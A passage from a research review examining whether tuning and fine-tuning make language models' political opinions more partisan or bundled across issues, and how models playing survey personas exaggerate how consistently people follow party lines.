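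The same cancellation could happen with party positions, as it did with Grok's answers in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. A reward model that favoured the left by 0.5 on gun control and the right by 0.5 on taxation would have an average lean of zero but would still push a chatbot towards one side on each issue.

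## Does preference training make a model's opinions more partisan?

Tuned models usually give more left-leaning answers than their base models on forced-choice surveys. The published comparisons show this shift, but they don't show that tuning links a model's positions on different issues. Most of them also don't separate the effect of preference data from that of the rest of tuning.

### Base and tuned models on the same survey

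*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 43 models on 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. The models had to answer as if they were US voters, with a single word such as "support" or "oppose". The researchers then placed models and voters on one left–right scale, which captured 32% of the variation in the answers. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model on the scale was on the Democratic side.

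For three model families, the researchers also tested the base version. They asked each version every question ten times, five of them with the answer options in reverse order, and used its most common answer.

| Model | Move left, 2022 survey | Move left, 2024 survey | Conservative answers before tuning (2022) | After tuning (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points | 47% | 20% |
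| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points | 41% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 points | 1.6 points | 26% | 17% |

The percentages are shares of the questions each model answered, calculated from the published variances. On the 2022 questions, the Qwen and Falcon base models were near the political centre, while the Llama base model was already between weak and strong Democrats. All three tuned versions scored about −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat.

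Base models are bad at following instructions, so some of their moderation may be noise. Reversing the options exposes a model that always picks the first one, and Aldahoul and colleagues dropped a fourth family, Mistral Nemo, for this reason. But reversal doesn't expose a model that tends to say "support" to any proposal, which would look moderate because the survey includes both liberal and conservative proposals. Ceron and colleagues found that the base, fine-tuned and preference-tuned versions of OLMo 3 leaned the same way on each of eight policies, with the base version's positions weaker. Tuning may therefore partly reveal a lean that the base model already had.

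A rough calculation suggests that random guessing can't be the full explanation. If each base model answered like its tuned version except when it guessed at random, Llama would have to guess on about 27% of the questions, Falcon on about 70% and Qwen on about 89%. Llama's figure is believable. The other two are harder to believe, because the Falcon and Qwen base models mostly gave the same answers when the options were reversed.

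### Is preference data responsible?

Tuning normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference training. Comparing base and tuned models therefore measures the combined effect of both stages.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the effects of fine-tuning and preference training separately. They tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tracked the models' answers to 550 questions on 11 subjects. Most of the change came from fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the training examples. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, which contains machine-written tasks, raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the pro-immigration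 share by 15.

Training on two popular preference datasets then changed the models' positions much less. The chosen and rejected answers in these datasets usually took similar positions and differed mainly in length, tone or style. The changes weren't always negligible, though, and they depended on the training method. With the same data, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO) and a variant of DPO called SimPO shifted answers towards support on abortion, immigration and climate change, by up to 27 points. With ordinary DPO, opposition grew more than support on immigration and climate change.

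Preference training can move a model further when the paired answers disagree. Bhatia and colleagues had another language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. DPO then moved the model a long way towards the chosen side, especially if it already leaned that way. PPO changed the model's support for immigration by at most 2 points, probably because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

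Ceron and colleagues counted 6.3 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, compared with 4.5 in its preference data and 1.8 in its main pretraining data. This also suggests that the shift Aldahoul and colleagues attribute to tuning may come more from example answers than from anybody's preferences. These two sources are hard to separate completely in commercial models, because developers often use a reward model to select the example answers.

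### Does tuning make a model's opinions more consistent?

Aldahoul and colleagues also report that tuning gives a model a "more internally coherent profile". They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's 46 answers. The variance is 0 if all the answers are on the same side and 1 if they split evenly. The median voter scored 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61. The models averaged 0.60, so by this measure they were about as consistent as strong partisans. Tuning lowered the variance from 1.00 to 0.63 for Qwen, from 0.97 to 0.67 for Falcon and from 0.77 to 0.57 for Llama.

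This sounds like evidence of bundling, but it isn't. The square of +1 or −1 is always 1, so the variance depends only on the average answer. If a share *p* of the answers is conservative, the average is 2p − 1 and

$$\text{variance} = 1 - (2p-1)^2 = 4p(1-p)$$

The variance measures how one-sided the answers are, so it contains the same information as the lean, without the direction. A variance of 0.79 corresponds to a split of about 73 to 27, and 0.60 to a split of about 82 to 18. When Qwen's share of conservative answers fell from 47% to 20%, its variance had to fall from 1.00 to 0.63, whichever questions it answered conservatively.

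A model could get the same score even if its answers were unrelated to one another. If it answered each question independently, with an 82% chance of giving the liberal answer, its variance would average about 0.58.

The measure is more informative about voters, because they lean in both directions. If each of the 46 questions split the electorate evenly, the average variance would be 45/46 × (1 − average correlation between questions), so an average variance of 0.79 would mean an average correlation of about 0.19. There would be people with one-sided answers on both sides, which requires the answers to be correlated. Nearly all the models lean the same way, so their answers can be one-sided without being correlated.

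Aldahoul and colleagues' alternative measure of inconsistency has a similar problem. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each respondent's political position, and used the uncertainty of that estimate as the measure. In this kind of model, when people answer the same questions, the uncertainty depends on their position on the scale, so it is largely another measure of political lean.

### Do models follow party lines issue by issue?

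The same study's results for separate issues are better evidence on bundling. On each issue, 0 is the average strong Democrat's position and 1 is the average strong Republican's, so a number below 0 is to the left of the average strong Democrat.

| | Gun control | Abortion | Immigration | Policing | Health care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.00 | −0.52 | −0.21 |
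| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.44 | −0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 1.05 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.46 | 0.84 | −0.21 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.07 | 1.23 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's positions come closest to those of a loyal Democrat. The other models depart from the party pattern on different issues. Falcon 3 is almost level with strong Democrats on guns but to the right of strong Republicans on abortion, while Grok 4 is roughly the reverse. A person with such a mix of views would be called cross-pressured. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and only 3% are to the right of the average strong Republican.

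In the published table, models that are more conservative on gun control are not clearly more conservative on abortion. The correlation calculated from the table's 39 models is −0.07, with a 95% margin of error from about −0.38 to 0.25. Among Americans, Abramowitz found a correlation of 0.48 between positions on gun control and on cultural issues such as abortion. The correlation between the models' positions on gun control and immigration is also close to zero (−0.01).

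Opinions on abortion and immigration are an exception, with a correlation of 0.57. The models may partly bundle these two opinions along party lines. The correlation could also come from a tendency to answer "support", if the survey's proposals on both issues are mostly conservative. Also, the 39 models aren't independent, since many come from the same few companies.

At least on guns, these figures show that the differences between models don't follow a single party line, but not whether any one model's position on one issue is linked to its positions on others.

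### When a model can decline to take a side

Many tuned models tend to answer political questions without taking a side, which a survey that accepts only "support" or "oppose" doesn't allow. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be...". The base model often completed them with partisan opinions, but not always the same party's. For example, it called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The tuned model described the issue or listed arguments on several sides, and Tam found its answers balanced on every political prompt.

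In other comparisons, models also gave more neutral answers after tuning. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on politicians' social media posts, and the share of neutral answers rose from 3% to 22% for Gemma, 0% to 11% for Llama and 5% to 16% for Qwen.

Tam suggests that forced choices may have produced the left lean in earlier studies. The type of question clearly matters. When Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to decide Supreme Court cases, the median variance was 0.99, so a typical model sided with the two parties about equally often. The political direction of a court case is rarely obvious from its description. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports that models lean left on abstract questions about Swiss politics but centre-right on actual Swiss ballot proposals. A model would produce this result without any change in its politics if it rejected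 more proposals once their costs were stated, because the left proposes change more often.

But a left lean also appears when models are free to be neutral. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* by combining 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They tested eight models from late 2024 on a large sample of the resulting requests. GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts on 69 issues and mostly took one side on 111, including some, such as racism and domestic violence, on which few people would want balance.

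For 20 issues, Röttger and colleagues could compare the models with Democratic and Republican voters. They subtracted the share of texts or voters against a policy from the share in favour, which gives a scale from −1 to 1. All the models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. The average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. (The voters were volunteers on a political quiz website, so they may not be typical of their parties.)

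On 10 of the 20 issues, the models' texts were more one-sided than the voters of either party, so the models weren't simply copying Democrats. On the death penalty, for example, Democrats were almost evenly divided, at −0.04, while the models were firmly against it, at about −0.5. Röttger and colleagues leave the cause open. A model might support same-sex marriage because its training favoured Democratic positions, or because its developers trained it to encourage fairness and kindness.

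### Reconciling the two kinds of test

The two kinds of test mostly measure different things: how often a model takes a side, and which side it takes when it does. Forced-choice surveys measure only the second.

A study of real conversations by Aldahoul and colleagues allows a rough check. They gave five newer models political questions that people had asked ChatGPT. Three other models labeled the answers, and a majority had to agree on each label. The last column of the table below leaves out the neutral answers.

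| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Liberal share of answers that took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | 83% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 80% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 60% |

Most answers were neutral. Among the rest, four of the five models took the liberal side 80% to 88% of the time, which is close to the 82% implied by the survey variance of 0.60. The match is partly luck, since the questions and most of the models were different, and the judges agreed with each other only modestly. Still, it suggests that forced choices exaggerate how often a model takes sides without inventing the lean. (In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues detected no effect on users' opinions unless they told the model to argue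 for a side.)

Grok leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. Its average lean was small because these strong positions offset each other, and the combination doesn't match either party's views.

Neutral answers make bundling harder to see. A model that lists both sides on guns and on abortion shows no position on either, so researchers have no positions to correlate, even if the model links the two issues internally.

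### A partisan direction inside Llama 3.1

Tam looked for such a link inside the model. A language model represents the text it reads as long lists of numbers. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a weighted sum of these numbers that separates Republican tweets from Democratic ones in the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. For a random pair of tweets, one from each party, the sum was higher for the Republican tweet about 93.5% of the time. The tuned model therefore still represents the difference between the parties, although its own answers are balanced.

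Tam then calculated the same score for the 84 unfinished sentences in both versions of the model. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 (standard deviation 0.235), and the tuned model's from −0.01 to 0.39 (standard deviation 0.07). Tam concludes that tuning kept the partisan direction but largely disconnected it from what the model writes. Artificially changing some of the related internal signals altered the base model's political text much more than the tuned model's, which supports this conclusion. Tam warns that the neutrality may be fragile, for example if a model detects signs of a user's politics during a conversation.

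The evidence comes from one small model, and Tam fitted the score only to the tuned version. The base model's scores seem to match the politics of its text, but they can't show that it represents party in the same way. A high score can also reflect style rather than politics. The tuned model's average score was 0.169, slightly on the Republican side, and Tam attributes part of this to a formal style with numbered lists, which was more common in Republican tweets.

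It is also unclear whether the partisan direction bundles opinions on different issues. A single score can separate the parties because the model has one general representation of party, or because the score adds up separate clues about taxes, crime and abortion. Tam broke the model's activity into 32,768 smaller features and found five with recognisable political content. One responded most strongly to Democratic tweets about social justice, on both abortion and guns, as a feature linking the two issues might. But it also responded, more weakly, to sentences about healthy breakfasts and buying a car, and in the tuned model all five features were inactive on all 84 prompts.

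## Does training a model on one issue move its views on others?

Training a model on one issue does move its views on others, at least when developers train it on written example answers. In several experiments, researchers trained a model on answers about one subject and found that its answers on other subjects moved in the same political direction, sometimes almost as far.

The most direct test of bundling inside a model is to train it to change its position on one issue only, then check whether its positions on other issues move.

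### Six topics, trained one at a time

The first demonstration came from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then trained copies of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B on one side's answers about a single topic, after removing training questions that also touched on the other five. GPT-4 labelled the trained models' new answers as left, right or neutral. (Three human annotators agreed with its labels fairly well, with kappas of 0.70 to 0.73.)

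The table shows how often the models' answers about crime and guns leaned right after training on right-leaning answers about each topic.

| Topic of the training answers | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 33% | 46% |
| Crime and guns | 94% | 88% |
| Economy and inequality | 87% | 68% |
| Gender and sexuality | 87% | 46% |
| Immigration | 76% | 27% |
| Race | 87% | 59% |
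| Science | 91% | 60% |

The sizes of these shifts can be compared by scoring left-leaning answers as −1, neutral ones as 0 and right-leaning ones as 1. On average, training GPT-3.5 on one of the other five topics moved its answers about crime and guns 88% as far as training on crime and guns did. For Llama, the figure was 32%. Training Llama on right-leaning answers about immigration moved its answers about crime and guns somewhat to the left.

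Some of this transfer is less surprising because the topics overlap. Chen and colleagues removed overlapping questions from the training data but not from the tests. For example, one test question under crime and guns asks whether the justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, so training on race bears on it directly. But overlap is a poor explanation for transfer between more distant topics. Training GPT-3.5 on right-leaning answers about race raised the right-leaning share of its answers about science from 5% to 41%.

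Chen and colleagues' instructions may also have exaggerated the effect. They told GPT-4 to write training answers that conveyed the values typical of one side, and such values apply to many issues. They also asked the trained models for answers that reflected "a distinct political ideology", so the tests partly measured which side a model picks when it has to sound political.

Another possible explanation is that the models had learned a partisan writing style that GPT-4 recognised. Chen and colleagues checked this with the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements written by people, and used a different model as the judge. All 24 trained copies moved in the expected direction, though some right-trained Llama copies barely did.

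Llama's positions on other topics moved substantially even when 1,000 one-sided answers about gender and sexuality made up only about 2% of the training examples. That is close to the share of political documents that Ceron and colleagues found in OLMo 2's preference data, although those documents take both sides.

### From economics to criminal justice

Graham and colleagues avoided openly political training text. They had another model, Claude Opus 4, write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of their 200 economics questions, all in dry academic prose. For example, the right-leaning answer about the best tax base focuses on how taxes on capital discourage investment, and the left-leaning one focuses on how capital income is concentrated among the rich.

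After training a copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, the researchers asked all three copies about other subjects. The ordinary GPT-4.1 scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). They defined the shift as

$$\text{shift} = \text{mean lean after training} - \text{mean lean before training}$$

so a positive number means a move to the left. Across subjects outside economics, the mean shift was +0.168 for the left-trained copy and −0.186 for the right-trained copy.

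| Subject of the new questions | Right-leaning training | Balanced training | Left-leaning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.23 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Hobbies and practical skills | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

On questions outside economics, the right-trained copy shifted on average about 80% as much as it did on new economics questions, and the left-trained copy about 65% as much. By contrast, the opinion articles in Coppock and Green's experiments had almost no effect on readers' views about other subjects.

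The two measures aren't fully comparable, because Coppock and Green asked people about specific policies, while the judge in this experiment also scored framing and emphasis. A model that started explaining crime through individual choices and incentives, as an economist might, could score further right without recommending a different policy.

Forced choices are better evidence that the positions themselves moved. Graham and colleagues wrote 159 questions with one left-leaning and one right-leaning option, so no judge was needed to score the answers. GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time before training, 42% after training on right-leaning economics, and 86% after training on left-leaning economics. On the criminal justice questions, the figures were 96%, 51% and 100%. All of these figures are averages over both orders of the options. The right-trained copy tended to pick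 whichever option came first, so always listing the right-leaning option first had made its shift look about 40% larger.

The economics training also affected answers about guns. On questions from a 2020 Pew survey, the left-trained copy's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.21 on a 0-to-1 scale of closeness. The right-trained copy's answers were closer to Republicans' by 0.03.

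The choice of judge affects the size of the shifts more than their direction. Three other models rescored the same answers, and their results correlated with the original ones at 0.98 to 0.99. Across judges, the average shift ranged from −0.14 to −0.21 for the right-trained copy and from +0.15 to +0.24 for the left-trained copy. Because these ranges overlap in size, the scores don't show which side's training shifted views on other issues more.

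### One package or several?

Economics is somewhat related to the other subjects, since someone who thinks that regulation usually backfires has a reason to doubt environmental regulation too. Musical taste is a better test, because liking country music is no reason to favour longer prison sentences.

Graham and colleagues wrote two sets of answers to 100 questions about music. One set preferred country, which they treated as right-coded, and the other preferred pop, indie and hip-hop. A copy of the model trained on the right-coded answers moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice and 0.31 on the environment. The copy trained on the other set moved to the left by 0.20 and 0.13. However, the answers expressed more than musical taste. One right-coded answer recommends songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which hints at broader traditional values.

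A third dataset contained 50 answers in the style of a workplace consultant who emphasises diversity and inclusion. It produced a mean shift of +0.152, about 90% of the effect of left-leaning economics. This is weaker evidence of bundling, because the answers openly discuss pronouns and the unequal treatment of women.

All these shifts are on a single left–right scale, so any movement looks like movement along a party line. The Political Compass instead scores economic and social views separately, each from −10 to 10. Positive scores mean right-wing on economics and authoritarian on social questions.

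| Training answers | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | −8.4 | −8.1 |
| Right-leaning economics, academic tone | −4.0 | −6.6 |
| Right-leaning economics, conversational tone | 1.4 | −6.0 |
| Right-coded music | 3.4 | 6.1 |

The two copies trained on economics moved 4.4 and 9.8 points on the economic scale, but only 1.5 and 2.2 points on the social scale. By this measure, 34% and 22% of the shift carried over to the social scale, much less than the judge's scores suggest. The copy trained on music moved far on both scales, although its training answers had nothing to do with economic policy.

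A German voting-advice questionnaire gave a similar result. The answers from the copy trained on conversational right-leaning economics best matched the positions of the free-market FDP, while those from the copy trained on right-coded music best matched the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament. The first copy's opinions were closer to a libertarian's and the second's were conservative across the board, so training on right-leaning material doesn't always produce the same set of opinions.

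Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that person would. This would explain why a copy they trained on the opinions of a snobbish lover of classical music, a type that fits neither party well, moved 0.08 to the left on the environment and 0.19 to the right on personal relationships.

Some of the associations may be much shallower than a personality. When asked which way to turn at a fork in the road, copies trained on right-leaning economics also became more likely to choose right, while copies trained on left-leaning economics became less likely to do so.

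### Did the model already link these issues?

Training might create links between issues or strengthen links the model already has. To investigate this, Graham and colleagues put five of the training questions and answers into the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics.

Left-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the model's answers on ten other subjects by an average of +0.15, compared with +0.20 after training. Right-leaning examples shifted them by an average of only −0.01, compared with −0.21 after training. Yet the same right-leaning examples shifted the model's answers about economics by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after training.

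With five examples of right-leaning economics in its prompt, GPT-4.1 therefore answered like a cross-pressured person. It took right-leaning positions on economics, but its answers on other subjects hardly moved on average, and those on criminal justice moved slightly left. Its answers on other subjects moved right only when it was trained on right-leaning economics. Training used 200 examples, which may explain some of the difference, but five were enough to change the answers on economics.

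The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Training on left-leaning answers about economics shifted its answers on other subjects by +0.087, and training on right-leaning ones shifted them by −0.039. But training on balanced answers shifted them further right, by −0.060, so by this measure the right-leaning slant doesn't explain Gemma's move to the right.

Gemma's results were somewhat different on the forced-choice test. It chose the left-leaning option 39% of the time before training, 32% after training on balanced economics and 21% after training on right-leaning economics, so the slant seemed to matter on this test. The GPT-4.1 copy trained on right-leaning economics was clearly to the right of the balanced copy on both tests.

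Graham and colleagues trained each copy only once, so their margins of error cover variation between questions but not between training runs. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shifts in GPT-4.1, because they went in the same direction with the academic, conversational and business versions of the economics data. It is harder to rule out for Gemma, where the shifts were small.

### Neurons that respond to every topic

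If one set of internal features influences a model's answers on many political topics, training on one topic could change its answers on others by altering those features. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked for such features in four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

They used Chen and colleagues' dataset to train a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each topic. They then ran the same text through both copies and compared the activity of every neuron in the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. They scored each neuron by the square root of its average squared difference in activity between the copies, and kept roughly the top 5% for each topic.

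A neuron counted as "general" if it was among those that training changed most for all six topics, and as topic-specific if it was among them for a given topic but not for all six. General neurons made up about 4.35% of the total and topic-specific ones about 0.65%, so the neurons that changed most were largely the same across topics.

A neuron can change during training without affecting the model's politics, so Zhang and colleagues also tested whether these neurons influence the model's answers. While the original model wrote an answer, they replaced only the chosen neurons' activity with values recorded from a copy trained to lean right. Doing this to the general neurons moved answers to the right on all topics, while doing it to the neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

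This fits the idea of shared features, but the comparison is uneven. The general group is almost seven times as large as the topic-specific one, so it should have more influence anyway. The scores also favour neurons that are highly active overall, some of which may have little to do with politics. And the judge had to label every answer as left or right, with no neutral option.

In a better-controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze the general neurons while training Llama 3.1 8B. Spillover to other topics fell by about a third, whereas freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't reduce it. The general neurons therefore seem to cause part of the spillover, but most of it remained, so other parts of the model must link the topics too.

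The partisan direction that Tam found in the same model could reflect either one general idea of party or separate clues about each issue. The swapping experiment suggests that the model uses at least some of the same internal processing across issues, though the direction Tam found may not be part of it.

### When the shift doesn't follow a party line

Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's political answers without making them more partisan. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. Each copy had just under 100 training examples, all of which asked for its favourite sports team and answered with only a team's name.

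Terry chose nine political questions in advance and expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. Both copies' answers changed noticeably, but in similar ways. For example, both expressed more support for the Second Amendment, which protects gun rights, than the original model did, and both supported abortion. Neither copy showed a clear liberal or conservative tilt.

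The copies may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. They also became less coherent, sometimes contradicting themselves or producing nonsense when asked to explain their ratings, so part of the change may be noise.

Terry's study shows why researchers should train matched copies of a model on opposite sides. If Terry had trained only the Southern copy and asked only about guns, training on Southern teams would have seemed to make the model more conservative. The coastal copy shows that a preference for Southern teams wasn't the cause. The balanced economics answers serve the same purpose in Graham and colleagues' study.

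It's unclear why training on music produced a partisan shift and training on sports did not. The models and training settings differed, and a team's name reveals much less about a person than a sentence explaining why country music feels more real than hip-hop.

### Would preference training do the same?

All four studies used supervised training on written answers. None trained a reward model or used comparisons between answers, so they don't show how much transfer a typical preference dataset would cause.

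Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, had a language model write two opposing answers to each prompt, then used DPO, a preference-training method, to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer the answers from one side. But the prompts came from broad collections of posts on Truth Social and left-leaning parts of Reddit. Because the training data covered so many subjects, a shift on any one of them could be a direct effect of training on that subject rather than on others.

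Törnberg and colleagues come closer to answering this question. They found that training a small Qwen model on one issue with DPO moved its views on others, but their simulated users were much more uniform than real ones.

Preference training methods such as DPO should remove some of the side effects of imitation. Imitation makes everything about an answer more likely, including its tone and its willingness to take a side. DPO trains a model to favour one answer over another, so whatever the two have in common should largely cancel out. This would reduce changes like those in Terry's study, where both copies moved the same way. It wouldn't remove transfer through a partisan feature, because two opposing answers differ on that feature.

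Ordinary preference data may still cause little transfer between issues, because they often barely change a model's position on the first issue, as Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest. Suppose preference training raises a model's support for one policy by 2 percentage points. Even if 80% of that change carried over to an unrelated issue, support there would change by only 1.6 points, which most tests of political opinion would miss.

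## Do models expect people to follow the party line?

Language models usually portray people as more loyal to their party's positions than they really are. The best evidence comes from simulated respondents, which are personas a model adopts to answer a survey. A researcher might tell a model to answer as a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican, then compare the answers of many such personas with those of real people.

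A model can predict that people will follow the party line even if its own answers are balanced. This matters for preference training when models stand in for human annotators. Liu and colleagues cite a documented case, AlpacaFarm, which simulates human feedback for research on training methods that use such feedback. AlpacaFarm is a research tool, so it isn't evidence that any commercial chatbot has learned from simulated partisans. But Ding and colleagues study systems that predict people's choices from their profiles, and these rely on the same ability as a simulated survey.

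### Three American surveys

Bang and colleagues compared their simulated respondents with real respondents to three surveys. In the first, 622 online participants answered questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. The second was the 2024 General Social Survey, which included questions on redistribution, guns, abortion and trust in institutions. In the third, 1,284 people answered questions about federal spending in five areas.

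In the table, each figure is the simulated value divided by the human one, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Model and survey | Correlation between unrelated issues | Gap between the parties | Spread within each party | Variation that party explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, five policy areas | 1.73 | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen 3.8, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen 3.8, federal spending | 1.58 | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
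| Gemma 4, five policy areas | 2.80 | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma 4, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma 4, federal spending | 2.04 | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, five policy areas | 4.65 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

When Bang and colleagues compared two separate groups of real respondents in the same way, the ratios for correlations were between 0.98 and 1.08, so chance differences between samples can't explain the models' results.

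Exaggeration on this scale would remove many cross-pressured people from a simulated population. Baldassarri and Gelman's average correlation across domains is 0.12. If two issues correlate at that level and each divides the public in half, 44% of people hold one party's position on the first and the other party's on the second. Multiplying the correlation by 1.58 would reduce that share to about 41%, and multiplying it by 4.65 would reduce it to 22%.

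GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest model and the only closed one, was the most extreme on every measure. But Bang and colleagues tested it on only one survey, and it answered all 14 questions in a single response, while the open models answered each question separately. This may have made its later answers more consistent with its earlier ones. The result therefore doesn't show that more capable models stereotype people more, though it gives no sign that the problem is disappearing.

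The models misjudged more than the average Democrat and Republican. Bang and colleagues also adjusted the simulated answers so that each party's supporters gave every answer as often as real ones did, but on the first survey the correlations between unrelated issues were still 1.21 times the human level for Qwen and 2.03 times for Gemma. Gemma's adjusted personas included the right number of dissenting Democrats on each issue, but too often the same Democrats dissented on multiple issues.

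### Why randomness only appears to help

Bang and colleagues tried to make the personas less predictable in three ways. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers more random. They also reminded the model that real people often hold mixed views, and gave each persona a life story. With Qwen, these changes brought the correlations close to the human level, but they also made the personas inconsistent.

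In the next table, consistency is how well a respondent's answers on one occasion match their answers on another, as a share of the human level. The last column gives the results after Bang and colleagues made each persona favour its most likely answers much more strongly, which brought consistency close to the human level. All figures are for Qwen on the first survey, after adjusting for party.

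| Persona | Correlation, relative to humans | Consistency, relative to humans | Correlation once answers are consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic description | 1.21 | 52% | 1.66 |
| With a reminder about mixed views | 1.06 | 44% | 1.59 |
| With a life story | 1.02 | 43% | 1.65 |

When real participants answered the same questions again ten days later, 8.1% of their answers moved to the other side of the scale. With these and similar remedies, the figure for the Qwen personas was 15% to 18%.

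Random answers weaken correlations in the same way as measurement error in a survey. Suppose the personas' settled opinions on two issues correlate at 0.40, and real people's at 0.20. If real people answer with perfect reliability and the personas with a reliability of only 0.5, both sets of answers correlate at 0.20. The simulated survey then matches the real one, even though the personas' settled opinions are twice as closely linked as real people's.

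This could mislead a developer who uses simulated people to produce preference data. A personalised reward model trained on many choices by each persona would average out much of the randomness and probably learn the exaggerated package of party opinions underneath. Bang and colleagues' remedy therefore gives each persona lasting disagreements with its party rather than more randomness.

Noise may also partly explain why Qwen's correlations were weaker than those of Gemma, the other open model. When personas were given only a basic description, Qwen's answers were about half as consistent as people's, while Gemma's were almost exactly as consistent as people's.

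### Other models and other subjects

The same exaggeration appears across many more models. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared personas played by 28 models with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. They measured constraint by how much of the variation in answers a single scale could capture and how strongly all the answers depended on one another, and found substantially more of it in the personas than in people. Accounting for the traits in the persona descriptions weakened the links between answers far more for models than for humans, which suggests that much of the extra constraint comes from those traits. The models also missed some of the smaller dimensions on which people differ.

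Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, created 14,000 personas from real respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 attitude questions as each persona, then measured the effective number of dimensions along which the answers varied. This number would be 15 if all the answers were unrelated and 1 if a single scale determined them all. It was 9.67 for the real respondents' answers, 5.03 for Gemini's and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini's.

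The number of effective dimensions depends on the average squared correlation between questions, so it can be converted into a typical correlation. If all 15 questions count equally, the typical correlation is about 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated correlations are therefore a little under twice as strong as the real ones, towards the lower end of Bang and colleagues' range. The questions covered subjects such as immigration, religion and trust, some of which are related, so the correlations don't purely measure party packages.

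The models mostly gave the answer typical of people with a given set of traits. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the estimated average answer of people with the same traits, and at 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the person they were imitating. Even the best possible guess from those traits would correlate at only about 0.44 (√0.192) with a person's answers, because the traits explain 19% of the variation in real people's answers.

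Repeating the questions doesn't recover the individual differences missing from a model's answers. When Suchecki and Florès tried this, the variation between runs was only 12% as large as the variation among people that the traits don't explain.

Withholding the trait that most influences a model's answers doesn't solve the problem either. When Suchecki and Florès did this, the next most influential trait took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. If a developer deletes party from users' profiles, the model may therefore rely on religion or personal values instead.

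### Simulated philosophers

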